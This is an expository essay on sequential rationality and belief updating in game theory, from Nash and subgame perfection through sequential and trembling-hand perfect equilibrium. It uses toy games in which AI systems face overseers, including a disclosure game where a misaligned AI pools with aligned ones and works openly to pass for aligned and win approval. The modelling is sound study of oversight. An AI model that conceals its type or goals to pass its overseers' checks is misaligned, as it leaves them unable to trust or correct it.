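# Sequential rationality and belief updating in game-theoretic models of AI systems and their overseers

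## What does it mean to act rationally at every point of a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several decision-makers do. Many of these situations unfold in stages, as when a buyer makes an offer and a seller answers, or a company submits an AI system and a regulator decides whether to let it run. In such games, a player often has to act without knowing exactly what has happened so far, and sometimes after a move that nobody expected. Sequential rationality requires a player's plan to be the best available from every point at which that player might have to move, including points that play would never reach if everyone kept to their plans. Kreps and Wilson (1982) made this requirement central to their theory of such games in *Sequential Equilibria*, where every decision has to be "part of an optimal strategy for the remainder of the game".

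This requirement is difficult to meet when a player does not know how the game reached the present point, because a plan can only be best given some belief about the situation. The player can work out that belief from what the others were expected to do, but has nothing to work it out from after an unexpected move. An overseer, meaning the human or institution that approves, tests, delegates to or switches off an AI system, is often in this position. It sees what the system does but not what the system is trying to achieve, and has to decide how to interpret odd behaviour.

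### The disclosure game

One small example, the disclosure game, can illustrate all the definitions. It adapts the beer-quiche game from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), in which a man who is either surly or a wimp chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. An opponent who sees the breakfast but not the man's temperament then decides whether to challenge him to a duel. In the disclosure game, an AI replaces the man and an overseer replaces the opponent. The game also adds the options to idle and to scrap the programme, and its payoffs are illustrative.

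Chance moves first and makes the AI aligned with probability 0.9 or misaligned with probability 0.1. Only the AI learns which it is. The AI then works openly (showing its intermediate steps), works closed (handing over only results), or stays idle, which ends the game. If the AI works, the overseer sees whether the work was open or closed and then approves it, blocks it or scraps the whole programme.

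The AI gets 2 if its work is approved and 0 if it is blocked, plus 1 if it worked in the way it prefers. An aligned AI prefers open work, and a misaligned AI prefers closed work. Scrapping gives the AI a total of −5, whatever it did. The overseer gets 1 for approving an aligned AI or blocking a misaligned one, 0 for blocking an aligned AI or approving a misaligned one, and −1 for scrapping. If the AI idles, it gets 0.5 and the overseer gets 0. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

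| AI and its way of working | Approve | Block | Scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, open | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | −5, −1 |
| Aligned, closed | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| Misaligned, open | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | −5, −1 |
| Misaligned, closed | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −5, −1 |

Such a game can be drawn as a tree. The root is the chance move, each branch is a possible move, and each path from the root to a tip is one complete way the game can go, with the payoffs written at the tip. The positions between the root and the tips are where a player has to choose. The disclosure game has two positions for the AI, one for each outcome of the chance move, and four for the overseer, since either kind of AI may have worked in either of two ways.

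The overseer cannot tell all four positions apart. After open work, it knows only that it is at either "aligned and open" or "misaligned and open". These two form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot distinguish. The two positions after closed work form a second information set. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, points out that the same moves must be available at every position in an information set, because otherwise the player could tell the positions apart by the moves available.

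"Aligned" and "misaligned" are the AI's types. A type is a player's private characteristic, drawn by chance at the start of the game with known probabilities, called the prior. Osborne credits the idea to John Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968. It lets us treat uncertainty about an opponent's characteristics as uncertainty about the outcome of a chance move. After an observation, a player revises the prior by Bayes' rule, which discards the possibilities that the observation excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In Osborne's example, a player gives three states the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, then receives a signal that occurs only in the first two. The player rules out the third state and now gives the first two probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Osborne's definition lets players start from different priors, but in many applications, including the disclosure game, they share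 the same one.

### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every information set at which the player could have to act, including those the player does not expect to reach. The AI has two information sets with three moves at each, so it has nine strategies, such as "open if aligned, idle if misaligned". The overseer also has nine. The AI's strategy includes a move for being misaligned even when the AI knows it is aligned, because the overseer does not know this and, to interpret open work, has to consider what each type would have done.

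Players may also randomise, either by tossing a coin once, before play, to pick a complete plan, or by tossing a fresh coin at each information set. The two methods are equivalent under perfect recall, the assumption that a player never forgets what it knew or did. Formally, according to the lecture notes *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, any two positions in the same information set must follow the same sequence of the player's own earlier information sets and moves. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a game with this property, every way of randomising over whole plans has an equivalent that randomises move by move. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) observes that nearly all of game theory, pure and applied, assumes perfect recall. The assumption holds trivially in the disclosure game, where each player moves at most once.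 It would fail for an AI system that cannot tell whether it has faced the same choice before, for example because a test looks just like real use.

The basic notion of a solution comes from *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). One list of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first does as well as possible for its player against the others' strategies in the second. A list that counters itself is an equilibrium point, now known as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash showed that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if players may randomise. Osborne suggests picturing an equilibrium as a steady state, in which players from large populations have met at random so often that everyone knows from experience what the others do and nobody has a reason to change.

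The disclosure game has a Nash equilibrium in which both types of AI idle. Suppose the overseer plans to scrap the programme after any work, open or closed. Each type then gets 0.5 from idling and −5 from working, so it idles. The overseer's plan is trivially a best reply, because when neither type works, the overseer never has to move and all nine of its strategies give it 0.

This equilibrium depends on a threat, and carrying it out would leave the overseer worse off than either alternative. The threat need not be certain. An AI that works in its preferred way gets 1 if the overseer blocks it, so if the overseer plans to scrap it with probability $s$ and block it otherwise, its expected payoff is $1-6s$. That is no better than idling when $s$ is at least 1/12. But if there were no chance of scrapping, no type would idle, because working in its preferred way would give it at least 1.

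### Subgame perfection, and where it stops

Game theorists had a way to rule out empty threats well before they had a theory of beliefs. Osborne illustrates the problem with a game in which each player sees all earlier moves. Player 1 chooses X or Y, and player 2 then either accepts the choice or spoils it. Spoiling gives both players 0. If player 2 accepts, X gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, while Y gives them 1 and 2, respectively. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses Y because player 2 plans to spoil X. But if player 1 did choose X, spoiling it would give player 2 a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

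Osborne considers two possible sources for player 1's belief in the threat, experience and reasoning about a rational opponent, and finds that neither supports it. If player 1 always chooses Y, experience will never show what follows X. But if player 1 sometimes chooses X by mistake, and player 2 acts sensibly whenever it has to move, player 1 will learn that X is safe. Reasoning about what a rational opponent would do leads player 1 to the same conclusion.

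In 1965, Reinhard Selten remedied this by requiring optimal play after every history. A subgame consists of a single position in the tree and everything that can follow it, provided that this does not split any information set. A list of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In Osborne's game, the position after X starts a subgame in which spoiling is not optimal, so only the equilibrium in which player 1 chooses X is subgame perfect.

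In the disclosure game, no subgame can begin at "aligned and open", because it would leave out "misaligned and open" and so split an information set. A subgame also cannot begin earlier, at the aligned AI's move, because the part of the tree that follows contains only half of each of the overseer's information sets. The whole game is therefore the only subgame, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including the one in which both types idle.

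Subgame perfection would rule out the threat to scrap if the overseer could observe the AI's type. Each of the overseer's four positions would then start a subgame, and in each one scrapping gives it −1 while the right decision gives it 1. The overseer would therefore approve the aligned AI and block the misaligned one. The aligned AI would work openly for a payoff of 3, the misaligned AI would work closed for a payoff of 1, and neither would idle. Hiding the type again gives the overseer no new reason to scrap, but it joins positions that the overseer can no longer tell apart. Those positions no longer start subgames, so subgame perfection cannot rule out the threat.

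Selten acknowledged in the abstract of his *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that his earlier definition leaves difficulties at unreached parts of the game. He called his first use of the word "perfect" premature and gave the old concept its present name, subgame perfection.

Striking out any move that is worse than some other move at every position in an information set would rule out scrapping, but not much more, as two examples in *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information* show. In both, player 1 can end the game at once, which gives each player 2, or choose M or R, which player 2 cannot tell apart. In the first example, player 2's threatened reply is worse than the alternative after both moves, so it can be struck out. In the second, the threatened reply gives player 2 a payoff of 2 after M and 1 after R, while the alternative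 gives 1 after M and 2 after R. The threat is then rational exactly when player 2 thinks the probability of M is at least 1/2. But in the equilibrium being tested, player 1 ends the game at once, so M and R both have probability zero.

The overseer's choice between approving and blocking is of this second kind. Blocking is right against one type and wrong against the other, so the payoffs alone don't determine which to choose.

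### Beliefs as part of the equilibrium

We can resolve this problem by making the players' beliefs part of the solution. An assessment consists of a strategy for every player and a belief at every information set, which assigns a probability to each position in the set. We write $\sigma$ for the strategies and $\mu$ for the beliefs, so $\mu(x)$ is the probability that the player to move assigns to position $x$ once play reaches the information set containing it. Two numbers specify the overseer's beliefs: the probability that the AI is misaligned given open work, and the probability that it is misaligned given closed work.

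With beliefs in place, the phrase "optimal from here on" has a definite meaning even where no subgame starts. Let $U_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid x)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff if play starts at $x$, player $i$ follows $\sigma_i$ and the others follow $\sigma_{-i}$. An assessment is sequentially rational if, for every player $i$, every information set $H$ of that player and every alternative strategy $\tau_i$,

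$$\sum_{x\in H}\mu(x)\,U_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid x)\;\ge\;\sum_{x\in H}\mu(x)\,U_i(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i}\mid x).$$

The left side is the payoff the player expects from keeping to its plan, averaged over the positions it might be in. The right side is the payoff it would expect from any other plan for the rest of the game. The comparison has to cover whole plans because a player who moves more than once may gain by changing two moves together even when changing either one alone gains nothing. It also has to hold at every information set, including those that play never reaches, so a plan can't include a threat the player would be better off not carrying out, even if nobody ever tests it.

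The formula takes the beliefs as given, and a player could justify a good deal by believing something absurd. The second requirement therefore ties beliefs to strategies. Let $P_\sigma(x)$ be the probability that play arrives at $x$ when everyone follows $\sigma$, and $P_\sigma(H)$ the sum of these probabilities over the positions in $H$. An information set is on path if $P_\sigma(H)$ is positive and off path if it is zero. On path, beliefs have to follow Bayes' rule:

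$$\mu(x)=\frac{P_\sigma(x)}{P_\sigma(H)}.$$

Suppose that an aligned AI always works openly and a misaligned one does so half the time. The probability that the AI is aligned and works openly is 0.9, and the probability that it is misaligned and works openly is 0.05. An overseer who sees open work should therefore assign misalignment a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 5 per cent. After closed work, the probability is 100 per cent, because only misaligned AIs work that way. If neither type ever works openly, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for open work, which is undefined.

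A weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs follow Bayes' rule on path. It is called "weak" because beliefs off path are unrestricted. Osborne calls it a weak sequential equilibrium and mentions that it is also called a "perfect Bayesian equilibrium", though that name also covers stricter definitions. Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium adds a condition, consistency, that links off-path beliefs to small probabilities of error. Every weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but the converse is false, as the example of the idle AI below shows.

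### What survives in the disclosure game

Let $q$ be the probability the overseer assigns to the AI being misaligned after seeing some work. The overseer's expected payoff is $1-q$ from approving, $q$ from blocking, and −1 from scrapping. At least one of the first two is always 1/2 or more, so scrapping is not optimal under any belief. The overseer approves if $q$ is below 1/2, blocks if it is above 1/2, and may do either if it is exactly 1/2.

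That rules out the equilibrium in which both types idle. Without the threat to scrap, each type can get at least 1 by working in its preferred way, which is better than the 0.5 it gets from idling. This argument is strong because it holds whatever the overseer would believe on seeing work when both types were expected to idle, but the payoffs here are unusually favourable to it. If scrapping had been worth 0.6 to the overseer, perhaps because it freed resources for a better programme, it would have been the best move for any $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't restrict beliefs off the equilibrium path, so the overseer could hold $q=0.5$ after any work and plan to scrap, and both types would idle in equilibrium. Sequential rationality removes only the threats that no belief could justify.

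With idling eliminated, the AI's two types either work in the same way or in different ways. In a separating equilibrium, each type makes a different move and so reveals itself. There are two ways to assign the moves, and neither is an equilibrium because the misaligned AI would gain by switching. If the aligned AI works openly and the misaligned one works closed, the overseer approves open work and blocks closed work. The misaligned AI then gets 1, but would get 2 by working openly and passing for aligned. If the moves are reversed, the overseer approves closed work and blocks open work. The misaligned AI then gets 0, but would get 3 by working closed.

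Randomising does not make separation possible. The aligned AI would mix open and closed work only if the overseer's probability of approving closed work were higher by 1/2, enough to make up for giving up the open work it prefers. At that margin the misaligned AI strictly prefers closed work, so all open work comes from aligned AIs. The overseer therefore approves open work every time, and closed work cannot be approved more often than that. The misaligned AI would mix only if open work had the same advantage of 1/2. The aligned AI would then always work openly, and the overseer would block any closed work because it could come only from a misaligned AI. To keep the margin at 1/2, the overseer would have to approve open work exactly half the time. But at least nine in ten of the AIs working openly would be aligned, so the overseer would approve all open work.

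In the two remaining outcomes, the types pool, meaning both make the same move. The overseer learns nothing from that move, so it keeps its prior of 0.1 and approves, since approving gives 0.9 and blocking gives 0.1.

If both types work openly, the aligned AI gets 3, which is the most it can get, and the misaligned AI gets 2. The misaligned AI would get 3 from closed work if the overseer approved it and 1 if the overseer blocked it, so the overseer has to block closed work at least half the time to keep the misaligned AI from switching. Blocking that often is rational only if the overseer, on seeing closed work, believes the AI is misaligned with probability at least 1/2. This belief is consistent with Bayes' rule because closed work is off the equilibrium path. It is also plausible, since misaligned AIs prefer closed work.

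If both types work closed, the payoffs are reversed, with the aligned AI getting 2 and the misaligned AI getting 3. Now the aligned AI might switch, because open work would give it 3 if approved and 1 if blocked. To prevent this, the overseer must block open work at least half the time, which requires it to assign a probability of at least 1/2 to misalignment when it sees open work. Open work is off path in this outcome, so Bayes' rule again does not determine that belief.

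The overseer gets 0.9 on average in both outcomes, since it approves everyone either way. The aligned AI gets one point less when everybody works closed.

*Lecture 3* of Wolitzky's graduate course at MIT (2024) shows that such multiplicity is common in signalling games, in which an informed player moves and an uninformed one responds. The best-known example is Michael Spence's model of education, in which workers study to prove their ability to employers. It has a continuum of pooling equilibria, in each of which all workers get the same amount of schooling because employers would assume that anyone with less was the least productive type. Since nobody gets less, employers never find out whether that belief is right.

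In the disclosure game, the second outcome is the hard one to accept. Nine in ten AIs are aligned, and aligned AIs prefer to work openly. Yet the outcome requires that an overseer who saw an AI working openly would raise its estimate of the probability of misalignment from 10 per cent to at least 50 per cent. The prospect of this reaction keeps aligned AIs from working openly. The definition of weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows the overseer to treat openness as a sign of misalignment in this way.

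## What should a player believe after a move that was not supposed to happen?

Off the equilibrium path, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, so weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium lets the player hold any belief. Kreps and Wilson restricted these beliefs using an idea from Reinhard Selten. Suppose that players sometimes make mistakes, so that every move has some small chance of occurring. Play then reaches every information set with positive probability, and Bayes' rule determines beliefs everywhere. If these beliefs converge as mistakes become rarer, we can use their limits as the beliefs of players who make no mistakes.

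### Beliefs as limits

To test an assessment in this way, we first alter its strategies slightly, so that each player makes every available move with positive probability. A tremble is the small probability of making a move that the original strategy does not call for. We then compute all the beliefs from the altered strategies by Bayes' rule, let the trembles shrink to zero, and compare the limit of these beliefs with the beliefs in the assessment. For example, suppose an information set has two positions, which play reaches with probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$. The beliefs are 1/4 and 3/4 however small $\varepsilon$ is, so they have the same values in the limit, even though both probabilities vanish.

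Formally, an assessment $(\sigma,\mu)$ is consistent if there is a sequence of assessments $(\sigma^n,\mu^n)$ that converges to it, in which every $\sigma^n$ gives every move positive probability and

$$\mu^n(x)=\frac{P_{\sigma^n}(x)}{P_{\sigma^n}(H)}$$

for every position $x$ in every information set $H$. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both sequentially rational and consistent. On path, the limit is just Bayes' rule again, so every sequential equilibrium is also a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

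Consistency requires only one suitable sequence of altered strategies, and whoever checks it may choose the trembles. Osborne (2018) points out in *ECO2030* that the altered strategies need not be optimal for anyone. But the choice is not completely free. A strategy assigns probabilities to moves at information sets, so a player who cannot tell two positions apart must tremble in the same way at both. This restriction accounts for much of what consistency rules out.

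### The launch game

An AI is aligned with probability 0.9 and misaligned with probability 0.1. A deployer, who does not know which, either waits or launches the AI. An overseer sees the launch but not the AI's type, and either allows or halts the launch. The payoffs are again illustrative, with the deployer's listed first.

| Moves | AI aligned | AI misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer waits | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
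| Deployer launches, overseer allows | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Deployer launches, overseer halts | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

Let $q$ be the probability of misalignment that the overseer assigns after a launch. Allowing the launch gives the overseer an expected payoff of $(1-q)-q=1-2q$ and halting it gives 0, so the overseer allows it if $q$ is below 1/2 and halts it if $q$ is above 1/2.

In one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the deployer waits and the overseer plans to halt any launch because it is certain that a launched AI would be misaligned ($q=1$). The overseer's plan is optimal given this belief. The deployer would get −1 from launching, so waiting is optimal too. Since nobody launches, Bayes' rule does not restrict $q$. Subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium either, because the only subgame is the whole game.

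The overseer's certainty is nevertheless peculiar. The deployer knows nothing about the AI that the overseer does not know, so a launch, however surprising, cannot carry any news about the AI's type. Consistency captures this. Let the deployer launch by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Because the deployer cannot distinguish the two types, $\varepsilon$ is the same for both, and

$$q=\frac{0.1\,\varepsilon}{0.1\,\varepsilon+0.9\,\varepsilon}=0.1.$$

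The trembles cancel, so $q$ is 0.1 all along the sequence and in the limit. With that belief, allowing gives the overseer 0.8 and halting gives 0, so the overseer allows the launch. The deployer then gets 1 by launching, and waiting is no longer an equilibrium. Osborne analyzes a game with the same structure, where chance tosses a fair coin and a player, after an unexpected move, assigns probability 3/4 to one side. Every strategy that could have led to the move implies a belief of 1/2, and restoring that belief also removes the equilibrium.

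Consistent beliefs can also support waiting. If the prior probability of misalignment were 0.6, the same calculation would give 0.6 after a launch, so the overseer would halt and waiting would be a sequential equilibrium.

Beliefs after a surprising move must also be consistent with what the player who made it planned to do next. In another of Osborne's examples, player 1 can stop, which gives both players 3, or continue and choose between M and N without player 2 seeing which. Player 2 then gets 1 for answering M with "left" or N with "right", and 0 otherwise. Player 1 gets 0 from M, but N gives player 1 1 if player 2 answers left and 5 if player 2 answers right. It is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium for player 1 to stop, planning to choose N after continuing, and for player 2 to answer left in the belief that player 1 chose M, since continuing would give player 1 only 1. But player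 2's belief contradicts player 1's plan. Player 1 would have to tremble twice to reach M, first by continuing and then by choosing M, but only once to reach N. As the probability of trembling approaches zero, player 2 becomes certain of N and answers right, so player 1 continues to get 5.

The discarded equilibrium is not even subgame perfect, because a subgame starts after player 1 continues, and left is a poor response there. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium can therefore allow threats that the older test of subgame perfection would rule out. Kreps and Wilson proved that the strategies in any sequential equilibrium are subgame perfect, so sequential equilibrium excludes these threats.

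### Two inspectors, one surprise

When several players see the same unexpected move, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium lets them interpret it differently. Suppose a developer can release model A, model B, or neither. If the developer releases a model, two inspectors learn that it has done so, but not which model it is. The first inspector can find faults only in A, and the second only in B. Each decides whether to inspect without seeing the other's decision. An inspector who inspects gets 1 if the model is the one they can find faults in and −2 if it is the other, while an inspector who does nothing gets 0. The developer gets 0 if it releases neither model, −1 if it releases a model and the right inspector inspects it, and 1 if it releases a model and the right inspector does not.

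An inspector will inspect only if it assigns the right model a probability of at least 2/3. If the first inspector is certain that a surprise release would be A, and the second is certain that it would be B, both inspect. The developer then expects trouble with either model, so it withholds both. Each inspector responds optimally to a belief that Bayes' rule allows.

Now let the developer release A by mistake with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$. Both inspectors derive their beliefs from the same trembles, so both assign probability $a/(a+b)$ to A. In the limit, as $a$ and $b$ go to 0, this shared probability can take any value from 0 to 1, but it cannot put at least 2/3 on both A and B. At least one inspector therefore does nothing, and the developer can get 1 by releasing the model that this inspector was supposed to check. Pimienta (2009), in *Bayesian and Consistent Assessments*,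 analyses a game tree with the same feature and traces the requirement that beliefs be shared to Kreps and Wilson, who described it as common knowledge of beliefs.

### Why signalling games escape

Consistency did a great deal in these examples, but it does nothing in the disclosure game. Consider the outcome in which both types of AI work closed. Let an aligned AI work openly by mistake with probability $a$ and a misaligned one with probability $b$. An overseer who sees open work assigns misalignment the probability

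$$q=\frac{0.1\,b}{0.1\,b+0.9\,a}.$$

The AI knows its own type, so it moves at a different information set in each case, and $a$ and $b$ can differ. We can obtain any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 by setting $b/a=9q/(1-q)$ and shrinking both trembles to zero at that ratio. For $q=1$, we can take $b=\varepsilon$ and $a=\varepsilon^2$, and for $q=0$, we can take $a=\varepsilon$ and $b=\varepsilon^2$. Every off-path belief is therefore consistent, so every weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the disclosure game is a sequential equilibrium, including the one in which open work counts as evidence of misalignment.

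The same freedom would return to the launch game if the deployer learned the AI's type before moving. Deployers of misaligned AIs could then be at least nine times as likely to launch by mistake as deployers of aligned ones, which would raise $q$ to 1/2 or more and support waiting again. Consistency permits this difference in trembles even though there is no apparent reason for it, since the deployer's payoffs do not depend on the AI's type.

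Pimienta found that, in a game with no smaller subgames, consistency restricts beliefs if two positions in an off-path information set both come after the same move, and that move has zero probability under the strategy. The launch is such a move. A signalling game has none, because open work by an aligned AI and open work by a misaligned one are different moves at different information sets, even though they look the same to the overseer.

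### Orders of improbability

Showing that a belief is inconsistent is awkward because consistency is defined with infinite sequences, and one must prove that none of them leads to the belief. An easier method is to assign each move an order of improbability, a whole number that is zero for moves the player's strategy uses and positive for moves it never uses. A move of order 1 is a rare mistake, a move of order 2 is infinitely rarer, and so on.

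*Characterizing Consistency with Monomials* (Streufert, 2007) introduces the idea with a parent putting identical twin girls to bed. Each twin either sleeps or giggles. The parent can hear noise but cannot tell the girls' voices apart, and must choose between two punishments, one harder on the first girl and the other harder on the second. An overseer with a single alarm for two AI agents would face much the same problem. If both girls plan to sleep, a noise has three possible explanations: the first girl alone, the second girl alone, or both. All three have probability zero, so ordinary probability theory cannot rank them. But if the first girl's giggling has order 2 and the second girl's has order 1, the three explanations have orders 2, 1 and 3, because the orders of separate mistakes add up. The parent should then blame the second girl, whose giggling has the lower order. Whatever positive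 orders we choose, both girls giggling has a higher order than either giggling alone, so no consistent parent can believe that both are awake.

The general statement gives each move $m$ an order $k(m)$ and a positive coefficient $c(m)$. The coefficient is the move's actual probability if its order is zero. Along the path to a position $x$, we add the orders to get $K(x)$, and multiply the coefficients and the probabilities of chance moves to get $C(x)$. Then

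$$\mu(x)=\frac{C(x)}{\sum_{y}C(y)}\quad\text{if } K(x)\text{ is the lowest in the information set, and } \mu(x)=0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where the sum runs over the positions that share the lowest order. Streufert proved that an assessment is consistent exactly when some choice of orders and coefficients yields its strategies and beliefs. In the launch game, both positions have the order of a launch, and their coefficients stand in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, which gives the belief of 0.1 at once.

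Kreps and Wilson had already proposed labelling moves with whole numbers, but Streufert found a gap in their proof. They ranked positions by improbability without showing that adding the numbers along each path could produce those ranks. Two of their main theorems depend on this step, including their result on how sequential equilibrium relates to Selten's concept. Streufert closed the gap with Farkas' lemma, a standard result on when a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Perea, Jansen and Peters had obtained a similar characterisation in 1997 by a different route. Dilmé (2022), in *Lexicographic Numbers in Extensive Form Games*, has since built a small number system for infinitesimal probabilities, so that one can calculate with them directly instead of using sequences.

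We can also use orders to find a restriction on the overseer's beliefs that is hard to see otherwise. Suppose we redraw the disclosure game so that the AI first decides whether to work or idle, and then whether to work openly or closed. Both types plan to idle, but if they do work, the aligned AI plans to work openly and the misaligned AI plans to work closed. Let $w_A$ and $w_M$ be the orders of working at all for the aligned and the misaligned AI, and let $s_A$ and $s_M$ be the orders of then choosing the unplanned way of working. For the overseer to be certain that open work comes from a misaligned AI, we need $w_M+s_M<w_A$. For it to be certain that closed work comes from an aligned AI, we need $w_A+s_A<w_M$. Adding the two inequalities gives $s_A+s_M<0$, which is impossible, so the overseer cannot hold both beliefs. Pimienta makes the same argument for an abstract signalling game in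 which the sender can end the game before sending a signal.

In the original disclosure game, where the AI picks one of three moves in a single step, the two beliefs are jointly consistent. The AI has the same options and information in both versions, so a modeller can change what the overseer may believe by choosing whether to draw one decision or two. That is hard to defend as a principle of rational belief.

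### Beliefs that fit no single strategy

Consistency is a technical condition, and Kreps and Wilson, who introduced it, were uneasy about it. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through $\varepsilon$-Perfect $\gamma$-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) quotes them asking what the definition of a consistent assessment ought to be, and reports Kreps's later view that many bodies lie buried in it. One way to make the condition intuitive is to imagine what a player would think after a surprise. The player's theory about the others' strategies has failed. A natural response is to adopt another theory, a set of strategies that could have led to the surprise, and derive beliefs from it by Bayes' rule. Beliefs that a single alternative theory can explain in this way are structurally consistent. Kreps and Wilson claimed that all consistent beliefs are structurally consistent.

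Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed by example that the claim is false. The twins' game tree closely resembles one of theirs. Suppose each girl independently giggles by mistake with probability $\varepsilon$. Both giggle with probability $\varepsilon^2$, and a particular girl giggles alone with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the parent who hears a noise assigns probability 1/2 to each girl giggling alone and zero to both giggling. A single alternative theory would have the first girl giggle with probability $x$ and the second, independently, with probability $y$. For the parent to rule out that both are giggling, $xy$ must be zero, so one of the girls never giggles. But then the parent should be certain that the noise comes from the other girl, so no values of $x$ and $y$ give each girl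 probability 1/2.

Kreps and Ramey found a further conflict even when a single alternative theory exists to explain the surprise. Under sequential rationality, a surprised player responds as though everyone will follow the original equilibrium from then on, but the alternative theory can imply that some players will deviate from it.

Both difficulties disappear if the surprised player may average over several theories. The parent could think it equally likely that only the first girl is misbehaving and that only the second is. But this makes the girls' behaviour correlated, since if the parent learned that one had giggled, they would conclude that the other had not. Kreps and Ramey regarded such correlation as natural if no move ever truly has probability zero. They also recognized that if this kind of correlation is acceptable, others may be too, including kinds that consistency forbids.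 For example, one twin's giggling might easily set off the other.

According to Pimienta, studies in the 1990s by Swinkels, Battigalli, and Kohlberg and Reny clarified the rationale for consistency by showing that it amounts to a strong form of the principle that players choose their strategies independently. Under this principle, the parent who hears a noise should not infer from one girl's lapse that the other has lapsed too. Consistency is therefore only as plausible as the assumption that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for two copies of the same AI system.

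### Selten's trembling hand

Selten's own concept, from his 1975 paper, is trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, or perfect equilibrium for short. It uses the same trembles as sequential equilibrium, but players take each other's trembles into account when choosing their strategies. In a perturbed game, each player has to make every move with at least some small minimum probability and chooses the best strategy that meets this constraint. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the minimum probabilities go to zero. The strategies along the sequence therefore have to be optimal under the constraint, whereas in a sequential equilibrium only the limit has to be optimal.

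Selten's trembles have to occur independently at each information set, and a game in KTH's lecture notes *Sequential equilibrium* shows why. Player 1 can end the game, with 1 for each player, or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can then end it, with 0 for player 1 and 2 for itself, or pass the move back. Player 1 finally chooses between an outcome worth 3 to each player and one worth 2 to itself and 0 to player 2. Sensible play leads to 3 each. But if mistakes affect whole plans, a player 1 who passes by mistake may be most likely to be following a plan that also ends with the worse choice. Player 2 then prefers to end the game, so player 1 is right not to pass. If trembles are independent, passing by mistake does not make a later mistake more likely. Player 2 can trust player 1 to choose well at the end, and the equilibrium in which player 1 ends the game immediately disappears. The notes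 formalize this by splitting each player into agents with the same payoffs, one for each information set.

The same notes sketch a proof that sequential equilibria always exist in finite games with perfect recall. If every agent must make every move with probability at least some small $\varepsilon > 0$, Nash's theorem still applies, so the restricted game has an equilibrium. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, some sequence of these equilibria converges as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and its limit is a perfect equilibrium. Each restricted equilibrium reaches every information set with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines the beliefs there, and these also converge (along a further subsequence if necessary). The limiting beliefs are consistent by construction, and the limiting strategies are optimal given those beliefs because payoffs vary continuously with the strategies.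 Every perfect equilibrium can therefore be paired with beliefs that make it a sequential equilibrium.

Not every sequential equilibrium is perfect. Suppose that two overseers decide at the same time whether to sign an approval, and each gets 1 if both sign and 0 otherwise. Refusing to sign is both a Nash equilibrium and a sequential equilibrium when both overseers do it, because each gets 0 either way if the other is certain not to sign. But this equilibrium is not perfect. If there is any chance $\varepsilon$ that the other signs by mistake, signing has an expected payoff of $\varepsilon$ and refusing has a payoff of 0, so both should sign.

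This gap between sequential and perfect equilibrium depends on an exact tie. If refusing saved the overseer a trivial amount of paperwork, worth more than $\varepsilon$, refusing would be strictly better and the equilibrium would pass Selten's test. Kreps and Wilson proved that the two concepts coincide for almost all payoffs. They also showed that sequential equilibria are exactly the limits of Nash equilibria in games with both small mistakes and small changes in payoffs (recounted in Dilmé, 2025, *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*). This makes sequential equilibrium useful in practice, because nobody who models a real situation knows the payoffs exactly. Sequential equilibria are also much easier to check than perfect ones, since optimality has to hold only in the limit.

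Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, relates sequential equilibrium to Selten's perfect equilibrium without using beliefs. An outcome here is a probability for each complete way the game can go. Fix a set of trembles, and call a list of strategies a sequential $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if every move played more often than its tremble requires has an expected payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best available at that information set. Since play reaches every information set in the perturbed game, Bayes' rule determines all the expected payoffs, and beliefs need not be specified. Dilmé proved that an outcome arises in a sequential equilibrium if and only if it is the limit of outcomes of sequential $\varepsilon$-equilibria along some sequence in which the trembles and $\varepsilon$ both shrink to zero. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero throughout gives the outcomes of perfect equilibria,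 so the two concepts differ only in whether players in the perturbed games may choose moves that are slightly worse than the best available.

Dilmé applies this to the beer-quiche game, and the same trembles work in the disclosure game. Suppose both types work closed, but at step $n$ a misaligned AI works openly by mistake with probability $1/(n+1)$ and an aligned one with probability $1/(n+1)^2$. When $n$ is 99, these are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Open work then comes from a misaligned AI with probability 0.001 and from an aligned one with probability 0.00009, so an overseer who sees it is about 92 per cent sure of misalignment and blocks it. Working closed is then strictly better for both types, so the outcome passes Selten's test as well as Kreps and Wilson's. The trembles that support it are odd, though, because at this step misaligned AIs work openly by mistake a hundred times as often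 as aligned AIs, even though it is the aligned AIs that prefer open work and the misaligned ones that dislike it.

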